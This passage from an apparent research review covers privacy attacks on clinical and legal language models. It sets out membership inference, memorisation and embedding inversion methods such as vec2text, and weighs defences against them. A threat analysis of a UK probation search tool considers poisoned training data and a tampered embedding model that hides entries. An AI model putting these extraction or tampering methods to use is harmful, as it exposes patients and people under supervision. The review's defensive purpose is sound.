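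Replacing names in the notes doesn't prevent membership inference. Sarkar and colleagues describe an experiment by Vakili and Dalianis in which the attack worked about equally well on notes with real and replaced names. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that such attacks can't measure the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues reply that the attack was never meant to measure that, because it tests whether the whole note was in the training data. Replacing names makes it harder to identify patients from the model, but somebody who already has a copy of a note can still test whether the model was trained on it.

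More recent evidence points to a smaller leak in at least one large model. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek and Yun (2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, with standard attacks and with reworded text. They found limited but measurable leakage and describe their results as preliminary.

### Synthetic notes as a substitute

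If de-identified notes still expose patients to membership inference, a hospital might train its models on synthetic notes instead. Sarkar and colleagues tested this approach by extracting key phrases from each real summary and asking GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to write a new note containing them in the same order. They trained the coding classifier on the synthetic notes, tested it on real ones, and checked whether an attacker could tell which real notes were used to generate the synthetic ones.

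| Training notes | Coding accuracy (F1) | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 8,066 real notes, up to 4,000 tokens each | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4,033 real notes, up to 3,000 tokens each | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 4,033 synthetic notes, 1,000 key phrases each | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 4,033 synthetic notes, 250 key phrases each | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Training on synthetic notes reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also gave little protection. Halving the number of real notes and shortening them reduced the attacker's AUC by as much as rewriting them as synthetic notes from 250 key phrases did. The weak protection is unsurprising because each synthetic note paraphrased one real patient's history. A synthetic note is therefore not necessarily anonymous.

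Another approach is to train the generator with differential privacy and then sample notes from it. A differential privacy guarantee extends to anything computed from the protected model, so the notes would have the same guarantee. They would probably be less accurate, since the noise added in training would obscure rare illnesses before common ones.

### Larger models and better-informed attackers

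Clinical language models have grown since 2021, and attackers can now use the simpler method of typing part of a record and letting the model continue it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave models the beginning of a patient's note and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced. However, an attacker who has the beginning of a note may well have the rest too.

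Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, varied what the attacker knew. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 378,035 notes from 192 American family practices. The notes still contained names, and each of the 26,948 patients had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses. The researchers prompted the model to write a note for a patient and asked GPT-5 whether the generated note disclosed a diagnosis.

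The same test was also run on similar patients whose notes the model had never seen, to distinguish memorization from guessing. The last column of the table shows how much higher the average score was for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Advantage from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
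| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor's name, practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

An appointment reminder could contain all the details in the last row, and an abusive partner could easily find one. When the prompt contained those details, 95.9% of the notes the model wrote included text copied from the patient's real notes, on average from 2.8 different notes. Such details come at the top of each note in this training corpus, so the prompt probably worked because it looked like the start of a real note.

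The table also helps explain the 2021 result. Lehman and colleagues gave BERT little more than a name, and in 2026 a much larger model also revealed little when given a name and public facts. BERT's failure to reveal diagnoses therefore doesn't show that a hospital can safely release a model trained on identifiable notes.

Two features of the test make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated the AUC only from notes that mentioned the diagnosis, and only about a third of notes mentioned abortion or HIV, averaged over all the prompts they tried. When the model disclosed an abortion in response to appointment details, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the test group had had one, compared with about 8% of all patients in the training notes. By Bayes' rule, the same disclosure would be right roughly 80% of the time among all those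 patients, which is still enough to endanger somebody.

The amount of text a model reproduces can also overstate the harm. When the model was given appointment details, 36% of the words it reproduced were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. But doctors often paste old text into new notes, and more than a third of the reproduced passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. This repetition probably makes a model more likely to memorize them. A hospital could remove repeated passages before training, which would also reduce the problem that copies cause for differential privacy.

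Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found far less leakage in a model that predicts the next event in a patient's history. They trained it on coded records, such as diagnoses and test results, from 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV. For patients diagnosed with depression, they gave the model just enough of each patient's history to be unique to that patient, then checked whether it predicted the diagnosis. At the best stage of training, it predicted depression in 16.4% of attempts for patients it had trained on and 16.8% for patients it hadn't.

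The researchers also designed a test in which medical knowledge is no help. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model on the result. The model could predict these labels better than chance only by memorising them. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others, so the model remembered a little about the training patients as a group but rarely enough to expose an individual. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients had an AUC of 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

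These results are compatible with those of Ronaghi and colleagues. The event model had 49.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Qwen3.5-9B. Its training data contained no names or pasted sentences, so an attacker could not ask it about a named person.

### What makes a model memorise, and how to reduce it

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied what causes memorisation during fine-tuning. They split the training data in half and trained one model on each half. For each token, they compared the two models' probabilities:

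advantage = log p(token | model trained on this record) − log p(token | model trained on the other half)

Both models learn that "blood" often comes before "pressure", so the advantage for that phrase is close to zero. If the first model gives a patient's diagnosis a probability of 0.40 from the patient's reference number alone, and the second gives it 0.02, the advantage is ln 20, or about 3.0. This suggests that the first model has memorised the link between the number and the diagnosis.

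The experiments on memorisation used published medical cases with invented patient numbers added, student essays containing personal details, and invented job applications. Memorisation increased with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and harder tasks. It also kept growing after the model had stopped improving on new text. The usual practice of stopping training at that point removed much of the memorisation but protected rare details least.

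In one experiment, the answers to a small share of the training examples were random numbers, which the model could only memorise. When these made up 1% of 2,000 examples, the model memorised them much more strongly than when it trained on them alone. It was still improving on the other 99%, so training continued and the model saw the random numbers several more times. A telephone number in a probation report is similar, since nothing else in the text helps to predict it. An agency should therefore test directly for leaks of such details rather than rely on good average performance.

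The method they propose, also called TRAP, adds a penalty when the advantage exceeds a threshold t:

loss per token = −log p(token) + w × max(0, advantage − t)

Here p(token) is the probability from the model being trained, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If w is 1 and the advantage is above t, the two log p(token) terms cancel, so training no longer pushes that token's probability up. TRAP doesn't require anyone to mark which words are sensitive. On the medical cases and the essays, it reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Differential privacy achieved the same reduction only by losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

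TRAP has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The finished model learns from only half of the records, which could be a serious loss for a small clinic. In the researchers' tests, it still offered a better balance than rival methods trained on all the records. Small differences between the defences in the medical tests mean little because those tests used only twenty memorised items.

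Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared differential privacy with three other defences. They found that methods applied after training generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently. Differential privacy greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable. A hospital that wants a provable limit on leakage may have to accept these drawbacks, because neither TRAP nor the methods applied after training provide one.

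### Legal text with a privacy guarantee

There is much less research on court records, and the closest experiment used public documents. In *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing*, Yin and Habernal (2022) considered an organisation that wants to share a model trained on confidential legal text. They collected 14 gigabytes of contracts and court decisions, mostly American case law, and treated them as private. They then continued BERT's training on this text using differential privacy with a privacy budget of ε = 5, which limits how much one training example can change the model.

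They then fine-tuned the model, without privacy protection, on public test sets. In the harder one, CaseHOLD, the model reads a passage from a judicial decision and chooses which of five statements correctly describes the ruling the passage cites.

| Extra training on legal text | ε | F1 on CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.617 |
| 2.3 GB, without differential privacy | No limit | 0.652 |
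| 2.3 GB, with differential privacy | 3.7 | 0.613 |
| 14 GB, with differential privacy | 5 | 0.636 |

Private training raised the score by 0.019, a little over half the 0.035 gained without privacy, and needed six times as much text. Privacy may reduce the gain by more than this, because Yin and Habernal report no result for a model trained on all 14 gigabytes without protection. On the easier test, deciding whether a sentence overrules an earlier decision, every model scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so legal training made little difference.

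The best private result also needed very large batches of 524,288 examples per training step. Training averages the noise over the whole batch, so noise of 100 shifts the result by 1 in a batch of 100 examples but by only 0.01 in a batch of 10,000. A larger batch needs somewhat more noise for the same ε, but the averaging more than offsets the increase. A single court or probation office may not have enough text to benefit, so several might have to train a model together.

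The privacy guarantee at ε = 5 is modest. If half of the candidates were in the training data, it still allows an attacker to identify members correctly up to 99.3% of the time. A real attacker would probably do much worse, but Yin and Habernal ran no attacks and measured only how the protection affects the model's performance. The guarantee also covers each training example separately, so it is weaker for a defendant whose case fills many passages.

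Vu and colleagues proposed a way to train word2vec that gives each person a separate privacy budget and stops using that person's text once the budget runs out. They set each budget with a model that predicts from someone's personality how much they care about privacy. A court could hardly justify giving a witness less protection on that basis, but it could use the method with the same strict budget for everyone.

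## Experiments that recover text from stored vectors

A hospital that never trains a model on its notes avoids memorisation, but it may still convert every note into a vector so that staff can search the notes. Organisations often guard these vectors less carefully than the notes. Some keep the documents in-house and pay an outside company to store only the vectors. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, write that such companies claim the arrangement is safe, which encourages customers to upload private data. The claim is based on the idea that a thief could not interpret the vectors.

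A typical text embedding has enough capacity to store a short text about fifty times over. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, 15 bits are enough to identify any one of them, so a text of 32 tokens (about 25 words) takes at most 480 bits. The embedding has 768 numbers, usually stored in 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits in all. However, developers train embedding models to preserve meaning, so only experiments can show how much of the wording survives.

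### From scattered words to whole sentences

The first attacks recovered words without their order. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan trained models to predict a sentence's words from its embedding, and recovered 50% to 70% of them. They also used embeddings to identify a text's author from hundreds of candidates. With 10 to 50 sample sentences per candidate, their method did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods of recognising writing style. In the same year, Pan and colleagues inferred the site of a patient's disease from BERT embeddings of medical descriptions with about 75% accuracy, in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*.

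Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) rebuilt sentences from their vectors, which neither of the attacks above did, using a method called vec2text (*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*). The attacker first runs the embedding model on a large amount of ordinary text and trains a language model to write a text from its vector. Given a stolen vector, this model produces a first guess, usually on the right subject but wrong in detail. The attacker runs the embedding model on the guess and compares the new vector with the stolen one. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, both vectors and the difference between the vectors, and writes an improved version. The attacker repeats this cycle with each new version, up to 50 times in the experiments.

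Suppose the stolen vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the first guess, "patient takes aspirin", has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Subtracting the guess's vector from the stolen one gives (−0.2, 0.2). The corrector has learned from millions of examples which changes of wording correspond to which differences. If it replaces "aspirin" with "insulin" and the new vector is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 1 and the attacker can stop.

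Comparing a guess's vector with the stored one gives this attacker an advantage over one who tries to extract memorised records from a trained model and can't easily tell a real diagnosis from a plausible but false one. Morris and colleagues treat a similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation, because they found no sign that different texts had the same vector. In one example, the text was an encyclopedia entry on a German painter. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town of birth. After three corrections, it matched the original exactly.

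These experiments tested GTR-base, an open embedding model, and text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial one from OpenAI. The F1 score in the table measures how many tokens match, in any order.

| Embedding model | Text | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | 81 | 8.0% | 84 |

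On the first of these tests, the word-recovery method from 2020 had an F1 of 51 and recovered no text exactly.

Longer texts are much harder to recover word for word, but many of their words can still be recovered. On collections of biomedical text averaging about 125 tokens, F1 was close to 60. Morris and colleagues did not test anything longer than 128 tokens, though popular embedding models accept thousands. An agency that computes one vector for a whole report therefore probably gets some protection from the report's length. However, search tools often split documents into short passages to make results more precise, and a nursing entry or a one-line alert about a violent partner is already short.

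The attack also requires little money or computing time. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages with OpenAI's model cost $35, and the slowest training run took about two days on four graphics cards.

Morris and colleagues tested the attack on medical notes from MIMIC-III into which Lehman and colleagues had put invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept those that still contained a name. The attack recovered 94% of first names, 95% of surnames and 89% of full names, and it reproduced 26% of the shortened notes word for word. Without the correction loop, it recovered only 11% of full names. The attack model was trained on Wikipedia, so the attacker needed no medical text.

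The attack recovered general clinical words such as "transferred" most reliably and specific descriptions such as "hypoxic" least reliably. It misspelt some names slightly, but an intruder with a list of local patients could easily match them. Earlier attacks had recovered almost nothing about named patients from BERT models trained on the same notes, because training blends each note with a million others, whereas a stored vector represents one passage. The test doesn't cover names that appear late in a long report, since the researchers kept only notes with a name near the beginning.

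### What the attacker must have

Vec2text relies on the attacker being able to run the embedding model. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction produced an exact match for 52.0% of texts when the attacker re-embedded each guess, and for 4.2% when the attacker couldn't. Attackers will often be able to run the model because organisations tend to reuse public ones.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the requirements of vec2text with those of five other attacks: GEIA, TEIA, ZSInvert, ALGEN and Zero2Text. Huang, Tsai and colleagues developed TEIA in 2024.

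| Attack | Must run the embedding model | What else the attacker needs | Trains an attack model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Yes | Many pairs of text and vector, which the attacker can make with the model | Yes |
| GEIA (2023) | Yes | Text similar to the victim's | Yes |
| TEIA (2024) | No | A small set of leaked texts with their vectors | Yes |
| ZSInvert (2025) | Yes | Only the stolen vector | No |
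| ALGEN (2025) | Yes | A small set of leaked vectors | Yes |
| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | Only the stolen vector | No |

All six experiments need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and their vectors. But attackers now need far less preparation. In ZSInvert and Zero2Text, a general language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose vectors are closest to the stolen one.

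TEIA suits an attacker who has found some documents with their vectors, perhaps in an old backup, but can't run the model that produced the vectors. The attacker trains a small converter that turns vectors from a different, public embedding model into imitations of the leaked ones. Training pulls each imitation towards the leaked vector for the same text and makes the similarities between pairs of imitations match those between the leaked vectors. The attacker can then produce any number of imitation vectors from ordinary text and train a text generator on them.

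Huang and colleagues tried this on the first sentences of MIMIC-III notes. They assumed that 4,000 sentences had leaked with their vectors, and they used casual conversation as the ordinary text. The table compares their attack with a simpler one trained only on the leaked pairs.

| Detail in the sentence | Recovered by TEIA | Recovered by the simpler attack |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.8% | 7.8% |
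| Sex | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Disease | 79.1% | 19.4% |
| Symptom | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| Medical history | 65.4% | 17.5% |

These sentences were easy to recover because, in the published examples, they follow a pattern of age, sex, past illness and reason for admission, so the generator had only to fill in the details. Even with 8,000 leaked pairs, the attack did far worse on news, film reviews and encyclopedia text, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.10 and 0.22 (identical texts score 1). Huang and colleagues identify longer sentences as its main weakness. Records with standard openings, including many custody records and pre-sentence reports, are therefore probably more exposed to this attack than free prose.

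Keeping the embedding model secret may not protect an agency from inversion, because Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify the model from a search tool's results. The attacker puts the same question to the tool and to copies of several candidate models that search the same documents, then rules out every candidate that returns a different set of documents. In a test with 13 open models, the researchers generated 7,433 ordinary questions, and 1,249 of them were each enough to identify the right model. So were all eleven strings of random letters that they tried.

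The attacker needs the same documents, so the method would not work directly on confidential notes. But if a court uses one model for both its published judgments and its sealed files, an outsider could identify the model from the public search page and then use it to try to recover text from vectors stolen from the sealed index.

### Repeating the attack on other models

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran vec2text with the attack models that Morris and colleagues had released. They exactly recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia texts, compared with 92.0% in the original experiment, and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, compared with 8.0%.

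Other results were weaker than the originals. The attack model released for OpenAI's embeddings had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered 4.8% of 32-token passages. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% using a separate model for short texts, which they had not released. An intruder would therefore want an attack model trained on passages of about the same length as the target text, which may mean training more than one. On biomedical text, the reproduction had a BLEU score of 8.6, against the original 22.8. BLEU compares runs of consecutive words and is 100 for a perfect copy. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original team used different versions of the model and samples of different sizes.

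They also tried the attack on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding model to capture. They recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI's embeddings, but none from GTR-base's. Hospital numbers and case references are similar strings, so an agency should not assume that they are safe because they look meaningless.

Seputis and colleagues used finished attack models, so their work doesn't show how easily someone else could build one. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text from scratch for three embedding models, including two current commercial services. Each training run took 32 to 62 hours on five graphics cards. They attacked 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

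| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts that the researchers had selected with keywords such as "patient" and "symptom", not medical records, and Elaasar and Lopes warn against extending the result to clinical notes. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the prompts easier to recover. Some of the success may be good guessing, because the researchers didn't compare the attacks with an attacker who ignores the vector and writes likely questions. They trained each attack only once, so small differences in the table could be chance,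 and they tested only English. They did not count how many names or other sensitive details the attacks recovered, and they tested no defences.

Other choices probably weakened the attack. It ran for at most five rounds and followed a single guess, whereas the attack that reached 92% in 2023 ran for 50 rounds and kept several candidates at each step. It was also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, while texts of 60 to 80 characters have perhaps 15 to 20. A similar mismatch worsened the results of the reproduction by Seputis and colleagues. The 47.4% is therefore neither an upper limit nor an estimate for hospital files, but it shows that people outside the original team can invert a newer commercial embedding model with modest equipment.

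### Adding noise and rounding

The most obvious defence is to add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing it, but this noise can also make search results worse. Researchers usually measure search quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the first ten results. Morris and colleagues averaged this score over a range of public search tests, using GTR-base and texts cut to 32 tokens.

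| Noise level | Search quality | BLEU of recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise at a level of 0.01 reduced the search's quality by 2% and the attack's BLEU score by 87%. Noise can hurt the attacker more because the attack uses the whole vector, while a search measures the vector only along the direction of the question. GTR-base vectors have 768 entries and a length of 1, so noise of about 0.01 in each entry displaces the vector by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. The same noise shifts the similarity that the search measures by only about 0.01. At a level of 0.1, the similarity shifts by about 0.1, which is evidently more than the usual gap between relevant and irrelevant documents, and the noise is nearly three times as long as the vector itself.

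The fall in BLEU overstates the protection that noise gives. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) added the same level of noise to ten public collections. On one collection of scientific abstracts, BLEU fell from 80 to 5, but the overlap in single words, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.94 to 0.36. Some of that overlap is words like "the", but an intruder who recovers "methadone" and a surname doesn't need the rest of the sentence in order. Morris and colleagues add that an attacker may still be able to infer the clinical area or the course of treatment when BLEU is low, and that one who trained on noisy vectors might do better than one who had seen only clean ones.

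Rounding the vectors is simpler than adding noise because there is no noise level to tune, and it also saves space. Seputis and colleagues rounded each entry to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. On NFCorpus, a medical search collection, the BLEU score of the recovered text fell from 63.1 to 20.7, while search quality went from 0.246 to 0.245. On a collection of short questions, the BLEU score fell less, from 35.9 to 27.3.

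An attacker can probably undo much of this protection because rounding is deterministic. Anyone who knows the rule can round the training vectors in the same way and learn to invert them, as Seputis and colleagues warn. The rounded vector also has enough capacity to hold the text, since 768 entries of 8 bits make 6,144 bits, more than twelve times what a 32-token text needs.

### Noise aimed at chosen details

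Ordinary noise falls equally on everything in the vector, including information that nobody needs to hide. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, aim it instead. The owner names a kind of information to protect, such as diseases. The system compares the vectors of sentences with and without words of that kind, and gives each entry i a weight m_i that is high if the entry helps to reveal them. It then draws the noise z with a probability proportional to

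exp(−ε × √(Σ z_i² / m_i))

Dividing by m_i makes large noise more likely where the weight is high, so an entry with a weight of 4 gets about twice as much noise as one with a weight of 1.

The ε in this formula belongs to a weaker kind of differential privacy than the one that limits what training can reveal. With ordinary noise, the probability of any result can differ between two texts by a factor of up to e^(ε × distance between their vectors). With ε = 10 and a distance of 0.5, the factor is e^5, or about 148. Texts with different meanings therefore get almost no guarantee, so the evidence for the method comes from measuring how well attacks work against it.

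Tsai and colleagues attacked MIMIC-III notes with vec2text at ε = 10 and counted the sensitive words it recovered.

| Kind of word | No protection | Ordinary noise | Concept-aware noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58.5% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| Sex | 88.4% | 43.4% | 28.5% |
| Disease | 70.4% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Symptom | 82.8% | 38.2% | 29.4% |

Targeting the noise helped in every row, but the attack still recovered nearly a fifth of the diseases. The result for sex looks better than it is, because an attacker could guess correctly about half the time without using the vector.

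In a separate test on financial questions, stronger noise protected more sensitive words but made search worse. At ε = 10, concept-aware noise cut the recovery of sensitive words from 77% to 32%, but search quality fell by almost a third, from 0.336 to 0.235. At ε = 20, search quality was nearly intact at 0.327, but the attacker recovered 53% of the words. Ordinary noise did slightly worse on both measures, so targeting the noise improves the trade-off slightly without removing it.

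How well a defence works also depends on the attack. On another set of sentences, concept-aware noise at ε = 5 reduced vec2text's recovery of sensitive words from 60% to 4%. Against the kind of word predictor that Song and Raghunathan used in 2020, it reduced recovery only from 53% to 18%. Unlike the older method, vec2text needs a precise vector. A supplier who tests a defence only against vec2text may therefore overstate how well it works.

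The method also depends on someone choosing the right information to protect in advance. Protecting one word reduced the recovery of similar words by 36% to 46%, but unrelated words gained much less protection. A probation service that listed illnesses but forgot workplaces could leave a victim easy to find. Tsai and colleagues caution that their method may give users "a false sense of security".

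### Storing questions in place of documents

Feng and colleagues propose a defence that keeps document vectors out of the store. A language model reads each document and writes questions people might ask to find it. The system groups similar questions, picks one from each of ten groups and stores the vectors of these ten "shadow queries" in shuffled order. A separate list links each vector to its document. A search compares the user's question with the stored questions, and an intruder who inverts a vector gets a question instead of the document.

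Across the ten public collections, the average overlap in single words between the recovered text and the original was 0.91 with no defence, 0.40 with noise and 0.27 with shadow queries. Average search quality was 0.431, 0.429 and 0.415, respectively. Shadow queries protected the text better than noise but reduced search quality slightly more. The reduction varied by collection, and on a collection of debating arguments search quality fell from 0.412 to 0.337. Against an attacker who knew how the defence worked, the overlap with shadow queries rose to 0.34.

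Word overlap may be the wrong measure for case files, however, because a single shadow query can reveal a sensitive fact. For a note about a patient's relapse, a shadow query might be "When did the patient start methadone?" The shadow queries for a document together contained between 48% and 80% of its words, depending on the collection. The tests used public collections with each document cut to 32 tokens, so it is unclear how the method would handle a long clinical or probation record. An agency that adopted it would need instructions that keep names and sensitive facts out of the shadow queries, and would then have to check whether staff could still find the right file.

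### Secret keys, encryption and access control

Some defences try to make the stored vectors useless without a secret. One multiplies every vector by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel this by rescaling each vector to length 1. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by a secret 7 gives (21, 28), and dividing either vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8).

Proper encryption is much stronger, but none of these studies measured how much extra computing it needs. Encrypting the disk protects a stolen drive or backup. It doesn't stop a dishonest host or an intruder inside the running system, because an ordinary vector store has to decrypt the vectors to compare them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers without decrypting them, and Kim and colleagues proposed using it to compare text embeddings in 2022. In principle it hides the vectors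 from the host with little effect on the ranking. It also needs much more computing, and an agency would have to measure how much more on an index of its own size.

Access control does not reduce search quality, and it is the main advice in the attack studies. Morris and colleagues say that owners should protect embeddings as they would the raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend access rules and retention periods that suit the source documents. In practice, staff who may not open a file should not be able to export its vector, and a contractor who may not read the notes should not host the index. These rules give no protection once an intruder gets past them, so it is still worth adding noise to the vectors or rounding them where tests show that search quality remains acceptable.

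Elaasar and Lopes note that some organisations keep only embeddings to hold less personal data, and may be storing recoverable text without knowing it. An agency that deletes a note on schedule but leaves its vector in the index may be doing the same.

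## What public records show about systems in use and known incidents

Few agencies publish enough about their software for outsiders to judge which of these attacks could affect it. The most complete public account describes a tool that probation officers in England and Wales use to search case notes. French courts and the Paris public hospitals have published details of their redaction software, mostly about how it works and how accurate it is. Reports of real incidents come mainly from security companies and describe malicious code rather than altered embeddings.

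### A search tool for probation case notes

The probation service keeps its records in a system called nDelius. Each person under supervision has a contact log of free-text entries about appointments, drug tests, unpaid work and the like. Staff used to search a log for exact words, with help from a hand-kept dictionary of synonyms and acronyms. These searches often failed because the searcher and the writer of the entry had used different words. *A Brave New Probation World* (2025), a blog post that reproduces part of the government's AI plan for justice, dates the launch of search by meaning to June 2025.

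The Ministry of Justice's *MoJ: nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search*, a transparency record from October 2025, describes how the search works. When staff add or change an entry, the system uses Mixedbread's free model mxbai-embed-large-v1 to turn the text into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A search compares the query's embedding with those in one person's log and returns every entry that scores above a threshold. The system also runs a keyword search with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by how often they contain the search words and how rare those words are. OpenSearch, the search engine, then combines the two sets of results.

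The Ministry runs the model on its own infrastructure, has not trained it further and keeps it at a fixed version. The Ministry reports 1,000 daily users and an average of 5,000 searches per weekday in March 2025. That was three months before the launch, so the figures probably count the older keyword search or a trial.

To test the tool, probation staff marked which entries were relevant to five search terms: accommodation, domestic abuse, police, safeguarding, and alcohol or drugs. The Ministry also tested invented misspellings, especially of names. The combined search beat the alternatives, though results varied by search term. The Ministry names the measures it used but publishes no scores, so an outsider can't tell how often a search for domestic abuse misses a relevant entry. Nobody outside the Ministry had tested the tool's performance when the record came out.

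The Ministry of Justice plans a formal review every 12 months, so the first was due in June 2026 if the year began with the launch. The Ministry's technical page *Person Search Index From Delius*, last reviewed in February 2026, confirms that the index stores each entry as both keywords and vectors. Its *AI Action Plan Explorer* (2026), which covers progress up to September, does not include the search tool in its case studies. Neither page mentions a change of model. In *Semantic Search*, officials write that they are extending this kind of search across justice services, so the same design choices may soon affect other kinds of file.

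### What each attacker could reach

A transparency record is a short public summary, so the Ministry may have made checks that the record leaves out. For example, the Ministry completed a data protection assessment of the search tool in June 2025, which may cover some of the gaps below.

An attacker could have planted text in this model's training corpus before its release in March 2024. Mixedbread's *Open Source Strikes Bread* (2024) reports that the developers "scraped a large part of the internet" and trained the model on more than 700 million pairs of texts. It doesn't list the sources, so the Ministry can't search the corpus for planted text. Staying on this version keeps out text planted later, but it also preserves any fault already in the model.

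Planting text in the search index is harder, because officers write the entries. Each search also covers only one person's log, so a planted entry can't turn up in searches about other people. A person under supervision can still influence their own log, since the entries record what the person says. That influence may have grown with Justice Transcribe, which records meetings and drafts summaries for the case record. The Ministry of Justice reports that more than 12,000 probation officers now have the tool. It summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and September 2026. If an officer accepts a summary with little editing, the person's phrases could enter the index almost unchanged.

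Because the tool returns every entry above the threshold instead of a fixed number, someone who planted entries could push a real one down the list but not off it.

A tampered model is a more serious possibility, since the Ministry uses the model exactly as downloaded. The keyword search limits the damage, because an officer who searches for "knife" will still see entries containing that word. But a tampered model could hide entries that describe the threat in other words, which the new search is meant to find. Officers may also have stopped trying several keywords, which would make hidden entries harder to find than under the old system.

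An unmodified model is easy to check because its files should match the publisher's exactly. The Ministry doesn't state whether it made this comparison or looked for triggers. It identifies the model only by name, explaining that the provider lists no sub-versions. However, the download page for the model, Mixedbread's *mxbai-embed-large-v1*, gives each change its own identifier. About six months after release, the page listed 23 changes. The tokeniser and the main weights file, in the safetensors format, had not changed since the first upload, but a configuration file had, and contributors had added copies of the weights in two other formats. Publishing the identifier and file checksums would show exactly which version the Ministry uses.

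The Ministry never trained the model on case notes, so an attacker who obtains only the model can't extract notes about people on probation from it.

The risk from stored vectors is less clear. The Ministry of Justice hosts the model itself, so no outside embedding service receives the notes. According to its *Probation Search and Delius*, access to entries depends on a user's role. However, an intruder could learn from the public record which model to run when trying to invert stolen vectors. The Ministry's tests compared search terms with "text chunks", which suggests that the index stores vectors of short passages, the easiest kind to invert.

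An intruder who copied the whole index wouldn't need to invert the vectors, because the search engine stores the notes alongside them. Inversion matters only if vectors are stored somewhere without the text, such as in a developer's test data, and the Ministry doesn't state whether this happens. The Ministry refreshes the index every week. If each refresh rebuilds the index from the current database, the vector of a deleted note should disappear within about a week.

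An attacker who can only send queries would need a staff account, could search only one log at a time, and would leave a trace in an audit log. The tool returns notes and has no chatbot that instructions hidden in a note could mislead. The audit log also needs protection, because staff may type the names of victims or relatives into the search box.

Outsiders can't examine many of the Ministry of Justice's other tools in this way. The Ministry publishes a transparency record, *HMPPS: Key Work quality assurance automation*, for software that scores the quality of prison case notes. But in September 2026 at least eight of the tools in the *Explorer*, including Justice Transcribe, still had no finished record.

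### Redaction in the French courts

The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, publishes decisions from courts across the country. It must first remove the names of the parties and other people in the case. Its data science team began designing redaction software in 2019, according to the court's report on AI (Cour de cassation, 2025). The court's working group prefers building such tools in-house because this costs less than hiring contractors, gives the court more control over its data and makes the tools easier to run on its own servers or a secure cloud.

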